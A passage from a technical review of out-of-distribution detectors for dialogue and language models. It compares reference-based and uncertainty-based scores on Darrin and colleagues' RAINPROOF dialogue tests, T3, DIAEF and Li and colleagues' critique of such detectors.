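Darrin and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but one can infer a plausible reason from the data. The normal inputs are short sentences on many subjects, so they don't form a few large groups, as hotel and train bookings do. A new Spanish sentence about a broken lamp probably has no close match among the references, and which reference comes closest is partly luck. The published matches for Catalan inputs mostly shared a sentence pattern, not a meaning. But a Catalan sentence often makes the model copy Catalan words into its English output, and those words are unlikely under nearly every reference. Averaging over all references would preserve this shared signal and reduce the effect of chance matches.

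A single odd reference could also make the minimum too low. If the model once left part of a Spanish idiom untranslated, the stored bag may resemble its output when it copies a Catalan sentence, and that one match would lower the score.

Neither explanation is complete, because with Fisher-Rao the minimum still beats the average on all three language pairs. Fisher-Rao gives less weight to words to which a reference assigns almost no probability, so its average may carry less of the signal from copied words. The reversal has limited practical value, because the Rényi divergence from uniform detected language shifts better on average and needs no references.

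The translation results show that the minimum isn't always the better rule. The minimum suits normal data that has distinct groups and where a close match is likely, which is more true of a booking service's data than of a collection of unrelated sentences.

### How many references are enough?

Darrin and colleagues tried reference sets of 10 to 2,000 inputs. Larger sets improved detection, but the gain was small beyond about 1,200. Using 1,200 inputs instead of 2,000 would reduce storage and search time by about two fifths.

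Adding references makes a mean more stable but doesn't push it in a particular direction, while a minimum can only stay the same or fall. The minimum should fall most for normal inputs, since new references tend to land near them, and this is why detection improves. Each addition also makes an old threshold more lenient, so the developer has to reset it on normal conversations. These must come from outside the reference set, because a conversation in the set matches itself and scores 0.

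Even if the AUROC levels off at 1,200 references, the set may not cover everything normal. If one conversation in 200 concerns lost property, a random set of 100 references has a 61% chance of containing no example, and a set of 1,200 has a 0.2% chance. For a subject that comes up once in 1,000 conversations, the larger set still has a 30% chance of missing it. This gap would barely affect the AUROC, since wrongly scoring 0.1% of normal inputs can change it by at most 0.001, but customers with that request might trigger a false alarm every time. A developer who knows about such requests should add examples of them rather than rely on random sampling.

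Search time need not limit the set to a few thousand. For α between 0 and 1, the closest reference is the one with the largest value of

Σ_i r_j(i)^α · q(i)^(1−α).

This is a dot product between a stored vector and a vector computed from the input. A single matrix multiplication therefore compares the input with all references, and standard software for finding large dot products can speed up the search further. At α = 0.5, the vectors contain the square roots of the probabilities and all have length 1, so the closest reference is also the closest in Euclidean distance.

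### One bad reference

The weakness of the minimum is that a single bad reference can determine the score. Suppose a company builds its set from past chats and accidentally includes a conversation about tomatoes. A later garden call with a similar reply then scores close to 0, however many genuine bookings the set contains. With a mean over 1,000 references, the same mistake lowers the garden call's score by only about a thousandth of its distance from a typical booking.

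Scoring an input by its distance to the k-th nearest reference limits the influence of stray references, but it can also make rare, legitimate subjects look abnormal. With k = 5, four stray conversations about tomatoes can't make a fifth look normal, because the fifth-closest reference is still a booking. Likewise, if the set contains only four conversations about lost property, the next one looks abnormal. In effect, k is the number of examples of a kind of conversation that the set must contain before the detector accepts another. In a set of 1,200, k = 5 is about 0.4% of the references.

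The best-known test of this rule comes from image recognition. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) took the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer and divided it by its length. They scored each image by the straight-line distance from its vector to that of the k-th nearest training image. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, which requires no shifted examples.

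They were motivated by the same doubt about the single-cloud assumption that Darrin and colleagues raise for text. A statistical test showed that the vectors within each image class did not follow a Gaussian distribution. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29.2% of shifted images, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance.

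The results behind the average are mixed. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five shifted sets, including photographs of house numbers, of which it accepted 9% and the neighbour rule 28%. It did very badly on the other two, accepting 68% and 84%, while the neighbour rule accepted 19% and 48%. The neighbour rule's advantage was therefore that it never failed as badly. For a developer who doesn't know which shift will occur, this may matter more than a lower error on the easy ones.

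Sun and colleagues also found that the distance performed poorly on unscaled vectors from a standard classifier. Dividing each vector by its length helped make it work, and a training method that pulled the vectors of same-class images together improved it further. The bags of distributions that Darrin and colleagues use already have a fixed total, but a language model's hidden states do not, so developers should probably rescale hidden states before applying the rule to them.

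The chosen k was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Both sets contain 50,000 training images, with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100, so k stayed below the number of images per class. These values would be far too large for 1,200 booking conversations, where k = 50 would make every subject with fewer than 50 examples look abnormal. For dialogue bags, Darrin and colleagues report only the minimum and the mean, so a developer has to choose k by judging how many stray conversations the reference set might contain.

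### Neighbourhood statistics from three encoders

All the rules so far apply the same standard across the whole reference set, although some subjects have many similar examples and others only a few scattered ones. *Trust The Typical* adjusts for this unevenness. It treats harmful prompts to a language model as OOD and trains its detector, T3, only on harmless ones.

T3 draws a ball around each stored prompt, with a radius equal to the distance to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The balls are therefore smaller where references are denser. For example, if stored hotel requests lie 0.1 apart, stored lost-property requests lie 1 apart and k = 1, an input 0.5 beyond the outermost hotel request falls outside every ball. An input 0.5 beyond the outermost lost-property request falls inside that request's ball. Minimum aggregation would give both inputs a score of 0.5.

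T3 also draws a ball around each test input, extending the ball to that input's k-th nearest neighbour among the other test inputs. With m stored prompts and n test inputs, it then computes four numbers.

| Statistic | What it measures | Expected value for normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | whether the input lies inside any stored prompt's ball | close to 1 in a large set |
| Density | the number of such balls that contain the input, divided by k·m | 1/m |
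| Recall | the share of stored prompts inside the input's own ball | k/n |
| Coverage | whether any stored prompt lies inside the input's own ball | at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^m |

T3 computes the four statistics separately with three text encoders, models that turn a text into a vector, so each prompt gets 12 numbers. It then fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers from harmless prompts, and flags inputs whose numbers are unusual. To avoid matching prompts with themselves, T3 splits the reference set in half and compares one half with the other.

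The second step can catch an input that is suspiciously close to the centre of the reference data, which a simple distance would miss. In an ideal cloud of points with 1,024 independent coordinates of variance 1, nearly all points lie about 32 units from the centre and about 45 units from one another. An input exactly at the centre would therefore be closer to every reference than the references are to each other. It would look extremely normal by minimum, mean or Mahalanobis distance, although almost no real data lie there. In T3, it would fall inside far more balls than a typical input, and the unusually high density could reveal it. *Trust The Typical* found roughly this hollow shape in the vectors of 10,000 harmless prompts.

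Because of how they are defined, however, recall and coverage respond mainly to odd prompts that arrive together and resemble one another. If one odd prompt arrives in a batch of ordinary ones, its ball has to expand until it contains k ordinary prompts, and by then it also contains about the usual share of references. Its expected recall is therefore about k/n, the same as for a normal input. To catch a lone odd prompt, the detector would have to rely on precision and density.

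### Harm or style?

T3's reference set contained about 40,000 harmless prompts, drawn equally from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of requests to AI assistants. On OffensEval and Davidson, two collections of offensive tweets, the version with the support vector machine flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful ones. The best competing detector flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. The AUROC was 0.996 for harmful prompts about code and 0.998 for those about human resources, and performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. Checking a reply every 20 tokens as the model wrote it added less than 6% to the running time.

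These improvements are very large, but the tests don't show what caused them. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones always came from the held-out part of the reference collections. In the OffensEval test, T3 therefore had to separate offensive tweets from polite requests to an assistant. Tweets have hashtags, user names and slang, so a detector that recognised only tweet style could do very well without detecting offensiveness at all.

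The language results raise the same question. If the harmless prompts were in English and the harmful ones in another language, the language alone could separate them. In the MOOD tests, the Mahalanobis distance reacted to the language of harmless Swahili conversations.

T3 also reduced wrongful refusals by 75% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. This shows that it doesn't simply react to alarming words. But OR-Bench prompts are written as requests to an assistant, so a pure style detector would accept them too. Harmless tweets from OffensEval and Davidson would be a more direct test. If T3 flagged them as often as the offensive ones, style would be the explanation. Benchmarks such as AdvBench come closer to isolating harm because their harmful items are also phrased as instructions, although their wording may still differ from the reference prompts.

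Sensitivity to style is an advantage for detecting dialogue shift. A booking service's detector should flag a telephone transcript that doesn't read like a booking chat, whether or not anything in it is harmful. The tweet results are better evidence that neighbourhood statistics detect a change of register than that they detect harm. They provide little evidence about near shifts, where the content changes but the style stays the same.

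## Detection results on shifted dialogue corpora

Darrin and colleagues tested both families of detector on the same dialogue shifts with the same booking model, so their results can be compared directly. The experiment is fairly old. They released the first version of the paper in December 2022 and published the final one in 2023 at EMNLP, a language processing conference. The model, DialoGPT, dates from 2019, so the results describe a small conversational model from before today's chat assistants.

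### One booking model and five other corpora

In the simulated scenario, the detector should interrupt the MultiWOZ-tuned DialoGPT before a misplaced reply damages the user's trust. The test used 3,000 MultiWOZ examples as normal inputs and examples from five other corpora as shifted inputs.

| Corpus | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | telephone conversations | 3,000 |
| MRDA | recorded meetings, 75 hours with more than 50 people | 3,000 |
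| MELD | conversations among several people, labelled by emotion | 1,109 |
| DailyDialog | everyday exchanges, such as small talk and the weather | 3,000 in each version |
| IEMOCAP | improvised or scripted scenes that express emotions | 805 |

DailyDialog appears in two versions, a plain one and DailyDialog Act. DailyDialog Act and the other four corpora come from SILICONE, a benchmark for labelling spoken dialogue. The model replied to every input, each detector computed its score, and the researchers compared the scores for each shifted corpus with those for MultiWOZ. They define FPR95 as the share of normal inputs that a detector wrongly flags.

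### Average results

These are the averages that Darrin and colleagues report for dialogue.

| Detector | Stored references | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | no | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Fisher-Rao distance from uniform | no | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Maximum probability | no | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Energy | no | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood | no | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Rényi projection | yes | 0.86 | 0.52 |
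| Fisher-Rao projection | yes | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The Rényi projection, which measures the divergence from the closest stored bag of distributions, has the best averages. The Rényi divergence from uniform performs much better than the older uncertainty scores but worse than the two best reference-based scores. Using references doesn't always help, since the Fisher-Rao projection, which needs a stored set of normal conversations, has the same AUROC as the Fisher-Rao distance from uniform and a worse FPR95.

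None of these detectors is nearly good enough for a booking service that wants to catch almost every shifted conversation. When the Rényi projection is set to catch 95% of shifted conversations, it also flags about half of the normal ones. Darrin and colleagues say dialogue shifts are harder to detect than changes of language because they are smaller, and that the problem needs further work.

The projection's AUROC is only 0.02 higher than the Mahalanobis distance's. Tuning could explain this gap, since Darrin and colleagues studied the effect of α on these same dialogue shifts and the Mahalanobis distance has no comparable parameter to tune.

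### Results for each corpus

The detailed tables by Darrin and colleagues show much larger differences than the averages do. They also include the maximum cosine score, a detector missing from the summary of dialogue results. It compares the direction of an input's hidden-state vector with those of the stored examples and uses the closest match, so it resembles minimum aggregation applied to hidden states. Each cell below gives AUROC first and FPR95 second.

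| Shifted inputs | Rényi from uniform | Rényi projection | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| DailyDialog Act | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.21 | 0.88 / 0.21 |
| MELD | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.91 |
| Switchboard | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.44 | 0.93 / 0.21 | 0.88 / 0.21 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
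| MRDA | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.42 | 0.94 / 0.21 | 0.94 / 0.22 |

The Rényi divergence from uniform has an AUROC at least as high as any other uncertainty score's on every corpus except DailyDialog Act, where likelihood reaches 0.85. Likelihood is erratic, however. Its AUROC on MELD is 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and even on DailyDialog Act its FPR95 is 0.94.

The projection does best outright on only two of the six sets, MELD and IEMOCAP. It ties with the Mahalanobis distance on DailyDialog Act, and one or both of the hidden-state scores beat it on the other three. These results don't fit Darrin and colleagues' claim that their detectors outperform the others in almost all scenarios. On plain DailyDialog, the Rényi divergence from uniform does as well as the Mahalanobis distance and far better than the projection, although they conclude that good results on dialogue require references.

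Even the small lead in the averages depends on how the corpora are counted. The detailed results have eight parts because MELD and DailyDialog Act each appear twice. SILICONE has separate versions of them for different labelling tasks, such as emotion and sentiment, but the detectors don't use the labels. The two MELD parts have identical results for all four detectors in the table, and the two DailyDialog Act parts are almost identical. The published averages for the projection and the Mahalanobis distance match an average over all eight parts, so they count both corpora twice.

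With each corpus weighted equally, the projection and the Mahalanobis distance both average 0.85. The difference between them ranges from 0.16 in favour of the projection on IEMOCAP to 0.15 in favour of the Mahalanobis distance on plain DailyDialog. The mean difference over the six sets is zero, with a standard error of about 0.05, so these results don't show which of the two is better in general. The cosine score averages 0.84 and has the lowest average FPR95 of the three, at 0.50.

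The Rényi divergence from uniform averages about 0.77 over the eight parts, slightly below the published 0.79. The Fisher-Rao distance from uniform averages 0.72 over the same parts, compared with 0.76 in the summary. The reason for these differences is unclear, but the lower figures would widen the gap between uncertainty scores and the best reference-based scores.

### Two very different kinds of error

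The Mahalanobis distance has an average FPR95 of 0.55, but its results differ widely between corpora. Its FPR95 is 0.21 on Switchboard, MRDA and DailyDialog Act, and 0.99 on MELD and IEMOCAP. The cosine score follows the same pattern. Both scores use the model's hidden states, so the cause probably lies in those states and not in either formula. The projection, which uses output probabilities, varies less, staying between 0.42 and 0.55 on all five SILICONE corpora.

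On MELD, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.74, well above chance, but an FPR95 of 0.99. Both results are possible if a small share of the MELD examples have lower anomaly scores than almost any booking conversation. To catch 95% of MELD, the threshold must then be low enough to include some of those examples, so it also flags nearly all the booking conversations.

A less extreme threshold represents the detectors' performance more fairly. Darrin and colleagues set their threshold so that at least 80% of normal inputs pass, and their recall figures are consistent with a detector that flags about 20% of normal inputs. The table shows the share of shifted inputs each detector catches at that setting.

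| Shifted inputs | Rényi from uniform | Rényi projection | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 77% | 52% | 80% |
| DailyDialog Act | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| MELD | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Switchboard | 55% | 82% | 90% |
| IEMOCAP | 50% | 77% | 54% |
| MRDA | 52% | 80% | 94% |

On average, the Mahalanobis distance catches 77%, the projection 76% and the divergence from uniform 60%. The Mahalanobis distance is still weaker than the projection on MELD and IEMOCAP, but it catches more than half of each corpus. A booking service that mostly receives stray phone calls would do better with the Mahalanobis distance, while the projection would be safer for one that receives emotional or acted dialogue.

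### Why the two DailyDialog results differ

The projection does much better on DailyDialog Act than on plain DailyDialog, while the Rényi divergence from uniform does slightly worse. The most likely cause is still how the researchers divided the conversations into examples.

The SILICONE examples are probably short. MRDA contains 75 hours of meetings, so 3,000 separate examples could average at most a minute and a half each. Many may be single remarks, since the benchmark is for labelling dialogue piece by piece. The plain version of DailyDialog comes from outside SILICONE and may contain longer stretches of conversation.

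The projection beats the divergence from uniform by 0.10 to 0.16 on all five SILICONE corpora but loses to it by 0.15 on the only set from another source. Its advantage could therefore depend as much on the format of the examples as on the kind of conversation. Short remarks may lead to short replies, whose bags can look unusual just because the replies are short. Text length had a similar effect in Saghir's spam test.

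A simple control for length would be to cut the MultiWOZ conversations into pieces as long as the SILICONE ones and repeat the test. If the projection's AUROC then dropped sharply, much of its success would be due to length.

### Limits of the design

The experiment used one model, DialoGPT, and one normal corpus, MultiWOZ, so the results may be specific to that combination. Tuning the model on everyday dialogue and treating hotel bookings as the shift would help to check this. If the Mahalanobis distance still failed on emotional scenes, the scenes would be a more likely cause than the booking data.

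Differences in register are another problem. MultiWOZ consists of typed service dialogues, while most of the shifted corpora contain transcribed or scripted speech. Phone calls and meetings include hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences, which are rare in typed bookings, so a detector could score well on Switchboard and MRDA by recognising these features alone. One could test this by rewriting the phone calls as typed chat and checking how far the AUROC falls.

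The results also include no near shift. Darrin and colleagues list MapTask, Oasis and SEM, three more parts of SILICONE, among their datasets but report no dialogue results for them. MapTask would have been useful because its speakers cooperate on a practical task. An even nearer test would leave one MultiWOZ service, such as taxi bookings, out of both the tuning data and the reference set and use it as the shifted data. Customers would still be making typed requests to a booking agent, so a detector couldn't rely on register to identify the shift.

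Nobody measured the quality of the replies, which is the most serious gap in these results. Darrin and colleagues argue strongly that researchers should judge a detector by its effect on the whole system, and they found in translation that some detectors remove sentences the model handles well. But they assessed this only for translation, because it has widely used measures of output quality. In the dialogue test, a detector gets credit for flagging a MELD remark even if DialoGPT answered it sensibly. This could happen quite often, because DialoGPT was trained on ordinary conversation before it was fine-tuned on booking dialogues. The AUROCs therefore measure how well a detector separates corpora, and it is not known how many bad replies it would have stopped.

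### Gradual damage to everyday dialogues

The response-ranking study by Lee and colleagues measures whether the model answers correctly and varies the shift in small steps, but it doesn't test a detector.

The model was a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, trained for one pass over the 11,118 training dialogues in DailyDialog. The 1,000 test dialogues yielded 6,639 test cases, because each turn after the first could serve as the correct reply. Each test case had ten candidate replies, nine of them random distractors.

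Lee and colleagues simulated unknown words by replacing between 5% and 50% of the words in a conversation, in ten steps, with words from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms. Each replacement had to be a single word that never occurred in the training data. If several qualified, the researchers chose the one whose spelling differed most from the original. They simulated missing context by taking 2,370 cases with exactly six earlier turns and deleting those turns one by one, starting with the oldest.

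Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 choices and 70 are right, its calibration error for that group is 0.2. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over several levels of confidence. They also computed the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right reply and 0.3 to a wrong one has a Brier score of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Lower is better for both measures.

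Both error measures rose with the damage, and Lee and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Dropout at test time switches off random parts of the network and averages five predictions.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of five models trained from different random starting points.
- Temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence on separate validation data and leaves its choices unchanged.

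The ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated overall. Temperature scaling also kept calibration fairly stable and required much less computation, since it uses only one model. Replacing the words BERT attended to most reduced accuracy more than replacing less important ones, but it hardly worsened the calibration of the ensemble or temperature scaling.

The steps in the word experiment are not perfectly comparable, because many dialogues had too few words with suitable synonyms. There were 6,609 test cases at a replacement rate of 20% but only 2,787 at 50%, so part of the change between those rates could come from which dialogues were left. The deletion experiment avoids this problem by using the same 2,370 cases at every step.

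Poorer calibration suggests that uncertainty-based detectors may fail, but it doesn't prove that they do. Suppose damage lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and its confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, leaving it badly overconfident. If confidence drops by about 0.1 on nearly every damaged dialogue and varies little among intact ones, a detector could still separate the two groups almost perfectly. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, while calibration depends on their values. Measuring how well detection works under gradual damage would require computing the AUROC at each step, which would be easy to add to this design.

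### Dialogues paired with images

Gao and colleagues measured detection for conversations that come with a picture. Their framework, DIAEF, multiplies similarity by label fit, as described earlier, to detect both mismatched pairs of pictures and conversations and pairs whose subject is new.

Most of the tests used VisDial, which has more than 120,000 photographs, each with a conversation of several questions and answers about it. The photographs have 80 category labels in 12 broader groups. Gao and colleagues chose "animal" as the unseen group because it was the most distant from the others on a measure combining word-vector similarity and position in WordNet. They also added 10,000 mismatched pairs, for a total of about 95,000 normal pairs and 37,000 OOD pairs, so animal pairs probably made up nearly three quarters of the OOD data.

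A second dataset, Real MMD, combines photographs with conversations from sources such as DailyDialog. The conversations weren't written about the photographs, so the two often match only loosely. For both datasets, the model CLIP converted images and dialogues into vectors in a shared space. Small networks trained on normal pairs then predicted the labels from those vectors.

Gao and colleagues used six standard OOD scores in the framework. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance and for the average of all six, each using the best-matching label. FPR95 here appears to follow the other convention, measuring the share of OOD pairs wrongly accepted.

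| Dataset and score | Image only | Dialogue only | DIAEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDial, Mahalanobis | 0.813 / 49.2% | 0.758 / 66.0% | 0.832 / 49.7% |
| VisDial, average | 0.747 / 62.1% | 0.727 / 69.8% | 0.799 / 58.8% |
| Real MMD, Mahalanobis | 0.699 / 54.9% | 0.512 / 93.5% | 0.768 / 63.5% |
| Real MMD, average | 0.638 / 77.2% | 0.530 / 93.7% | 0.728 / 78.1% |

Combining the two sources improves AUROC in every row, by 0.02 to 0.09 over the image alone. FPR95 improves in only one of the four rows, and it gets clearly worse for the Mahalanobis distance on Real MMD. The label rule also affects AUROC. With raw logits on VisDial, DIAEF's AUROC was 0.826 when it used the best-matching label and 0.499 when it added up all labels. Gao and colleagues think the sum includes too much noise from irrelevant labels.

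DIAEF also outperformed using images or dialogue alone with a second image-and-text model, BLIP. Its average AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.702 for images alone and 0.667 for dialogue alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on CLIP.

Detection using only the dialogue performs close to chance on Real MMD. Gao and colleagues attribute this to words in the conversation that are unrelated to the labels. The dataset probably makes this worse because a label can come from the image alone. For example, a chat about weekend plans paired with a photograph of a dog can be labeled "animal" even if nobody mentions an animal, and no text detector could infer that label from the chat.

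The similarity term helps only when mismatched pairs occur. Normal VisDial pairs mostly had a similarity of around 0.25, while similarities for OOD pairs peaked at about 0.25 and 0.15. Multiplying by similarity therefore cuts a typical mismatched pair's score by 40% compared with a matched one. In an example that used only the image's label score, this reduced FPR95 from about 58% to 54%.

When Gao and colleagues removed the mismatched pairs from the VisDial test, the similarity term made detection worse. The average FPR95 was 48.5% without the term and 58.1% with it, compared with 52.4% for images alone. A picture of an animal and a conversation about that animal are very similar, so multiplying by their similarity can make an unfamiliar pair look more normal. A developer would need some idea of how common mismatches are before deciding how heavily to weight the term. None of these averages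 covers mismatched pairs alone, so it is hard to say how many mismatched pairs DIAEF catches.

The dialogue-only VisDial results may be the most informative for plain text systems. The normal and OOD conversations have the same question-and-answer form and differ mainly in subject, so detectors can't rely much on register. The average AUROC was 0.727, even though the researchers had picked the unseen subject for being very different from the rest. This is well below the best results on Switchboard and MRDA. The models and detectors differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with changes in register making the RAINPROOF test easier.

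### Newer chat models

There appears to be no published rerun of the RAINPROOF dialogue experiment on a chat model from 2025 or 2026, although a brief search could have missed one. The closest recent dialogue work is the routing system by Zaera and colleagues, which passes uncertain queries to a tuned large language model. They report state-of-the-art results on standard out-of-scope benchmarks and on real queries from a deployed system. However, the out-of-scope inputs in these tests are requests the service doesn't support, rather than whole conversations of another kind.

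A rerun wouldn't take much computing. The model has to write one reply to each of about 17,000 examples from the normal inputs and the six distinct shifted sets, plus up to 2,000 references. An open-weight model would provide the next-token distributions and hidden states that the detectors need.

The old ranking might not hold for a current assistant instructed to handle only bookings. Such an assistant could give the garden callers and other off-topic users nearly the same polite refusal. It would probably generate that refusal with high confidence, so the reply might receive a normal uncertainty score. The projection could do better because a refusal differs considerably from an ordinary booking reply, but only if the stored conversations contain few refusals.

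## Conditions under which each family works

The ranking of detectors has varied across tests so far. Stored references improved detection on most of the dialogue corpora, but the divergence from uniform, which uses none, did better on changes of language. An input's resemblance to the normal data and the model's confidence in its reply can vary independently, so considering them separately helps predict which kind of detector will work.

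### Familiar inputs and confident replies

The table below uses the four-word vocabulary again. The booking service has stored its replies to two ordinary customers, one who wants a hotel and one who wants to travel to Ely, a city near Cambridge. The last column shows the Rényi divergence at α = 0.5 from the closer of these two replies.

| Input | Probabilities of hotel, taxi, train, tomato | Entropy | Distance |
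|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel for two nights | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Trip to Ely | 0.04, 0.46, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Garden call, model offers a hotel | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Garden call, model discusses tomatoes | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| Garden call, model has no favourite | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The hotel request is familiar and easy, so both scores are low. The trip to Ely is familiar but ambiguous, because a taxi and a train are both good answers. Its distance is 0, but an uncertainty-based detector with a threshold of 0.9 would raise a false alarm.

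The garden call is unfamiliar however the model responds. If the model spreads its probability evenly across replies, the entropy is the highest in the table and the entropy detector catches the call. If the model puts most of its probability on one reply, the entropy is no higher than for the hotel request and the detector misses the call. A reference-based detector can still catch it if that reply is about tomatoes. But if the reply offers a hotel, the output probabilities are the same as for a real hotel request, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two, though the hidden states might still differ.

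*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives dialogue as an example of a task in which one prompt has many valid replies. The resulting uncertainty is called aleatoric, while uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mainly on English that receives input in a language it saw little of in training. More data would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty between two valid answers, such as taking a taxi or a train.

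Entropy mixes the two kinds. With M models that make predictions p_1 to p_M, whose average is p̄, one can separate them:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, and the term I measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models both give "taxi" and "train" a probability of 0.5 for the trip to Ely. The total entropy is 0.69, and all of it is uncertainty within each model. If one model instead gives "hotel" a probability of 1 for the garden call and the other gives "taxi" a probability of 1, the total is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement between the models.

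Recent work on wrong answers supports this separation. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, different models disagreed significantly more about wrong answers than right ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate signal for input ambiguity improved error prediction across models, datasets and uncertainty scores. Neither result is about dialogue shift, but both suggest that a single uncertainty score leaves out useful information.

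### New phrasing and new requests

Detectors that measure distance from references also make errors. A customer who writes "any digs going near the cathedral tonight, pal?" wants an ordinary guesthouse, but the message may lie far from every reference because few MultiWOZ customers write like this. "Which hotel is hiring taxi drivers?" may lie close to many stored bookings because its words are common in MultiWOZ, even though the service can't help with the request.

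These errors also depend on what the detector compares. A detector that compares replies should not flag the slang if the model still offers a guesthouse as usual. It would probably miss the question about jobs if the model recommends a hotel. A detector that compares hidden states might catch that question, but only if the difference between booking and hiring is large enough to affect the distance.

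### The case against both families

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these errors have a common cause and that better scores won't remove them. A classifier learns to separate the classes in its training data. Its uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between those classes, and a distance between its internal features measures how unusual an input is in the features it learned for separating them. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

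Most of Li and colleagues' experiments use image classifiers. Many photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes. Classifiers' predictions for these photographs are uncertain for much the same reason that a booking model's prediction is uncertain for the trip to Ely. When Li and colleagues compared these normal photographs with photographs of unseen classes, uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified pictures of dogs as trucks with high confidence, almost the same as for real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three sets of shifted images, the maximum-probability score wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of shifted images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones.

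To test distance-based detection, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and again used dogs as the shifted class. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

A distance can fail to detect shifted images even when their features differ from those of normal images, because only a few directions in the feature space distinguish them and the distance includes every direction. In the ImageNet tests, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required shifted examples, and the directions that helped most with one set of shifted images made detection worse on others.

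Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

- Adding an uncertainty score to a distance helped on some image sets but not on others.
- Training a classifier to be unsure about a sample of outliers improved the detection of most new classes. However, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only when later outliers resembled those used in training. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice.
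- Disagreement between models shrinks as normal data accumulate. With unlimited normal data, the models would agree everywhere, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

Modelling the normal data more accurately doesn't reliably help either. The odds that x is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p_ID(x), so the best score also depends on what the shifted data look like. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and shifted inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A detector that scores inputs by their density under a perfect model of the normal data has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also gives high OOD scores to normal inputs far below 0. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks larger values as more likely to be OOD and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

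### How much of this applies to dialogue models

Li and colleagues ran one test on text, using BART, a language model, tuned on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual 95% threshold, detection using uncertainty scores wrongly accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI (sentences about image captions) and 83% to 88% of examples from QNLI (drawn from questions about Wikipedia).

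Accepting most of the SNLI examples was the right decision if BART classified them about as accurately as a different classifier did in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. That classifier was right on 80% of SNLI examples and 85% of MultiNLI ones.

A model that writes replies also has to learn more than a classifier does, because predicting the next word in all sorts of text requires it to represent subject, tone and much else. DialoGPT had already been trained on ordinary conversation, so its hidden states for a garden call and a hotel request are unlikely to overlap as badly as the features for the dogs and cats. Li and colleagues also found that broad pretraining helps. But even with features from the largest image model they tested, a linear classifier trained on both normal and shifted examples had an AUROC more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this shortfall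 irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have done better.

The problem of irrelevant directions probably applies to dialogue. Harmless Swahili conversations set off the safety monitor described earlier because their language affected the distance far more than their content did. Saghir similarly found that distance did worse on ironic tweets than a classifier trained on labelled examples, with an AUROC of 0.435 against 0.614 using the same features.

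Ambiguity probably causes even more trouble for dialogue models than for image classifiers, because a photograph usually has only a few plausible labels, while a good reply can begin in dozens of ways. A dialogue model's uncertainty would therefore be high and variable even on normal inputs, making shifted inputs harder for an uncertainty-based detector to find.

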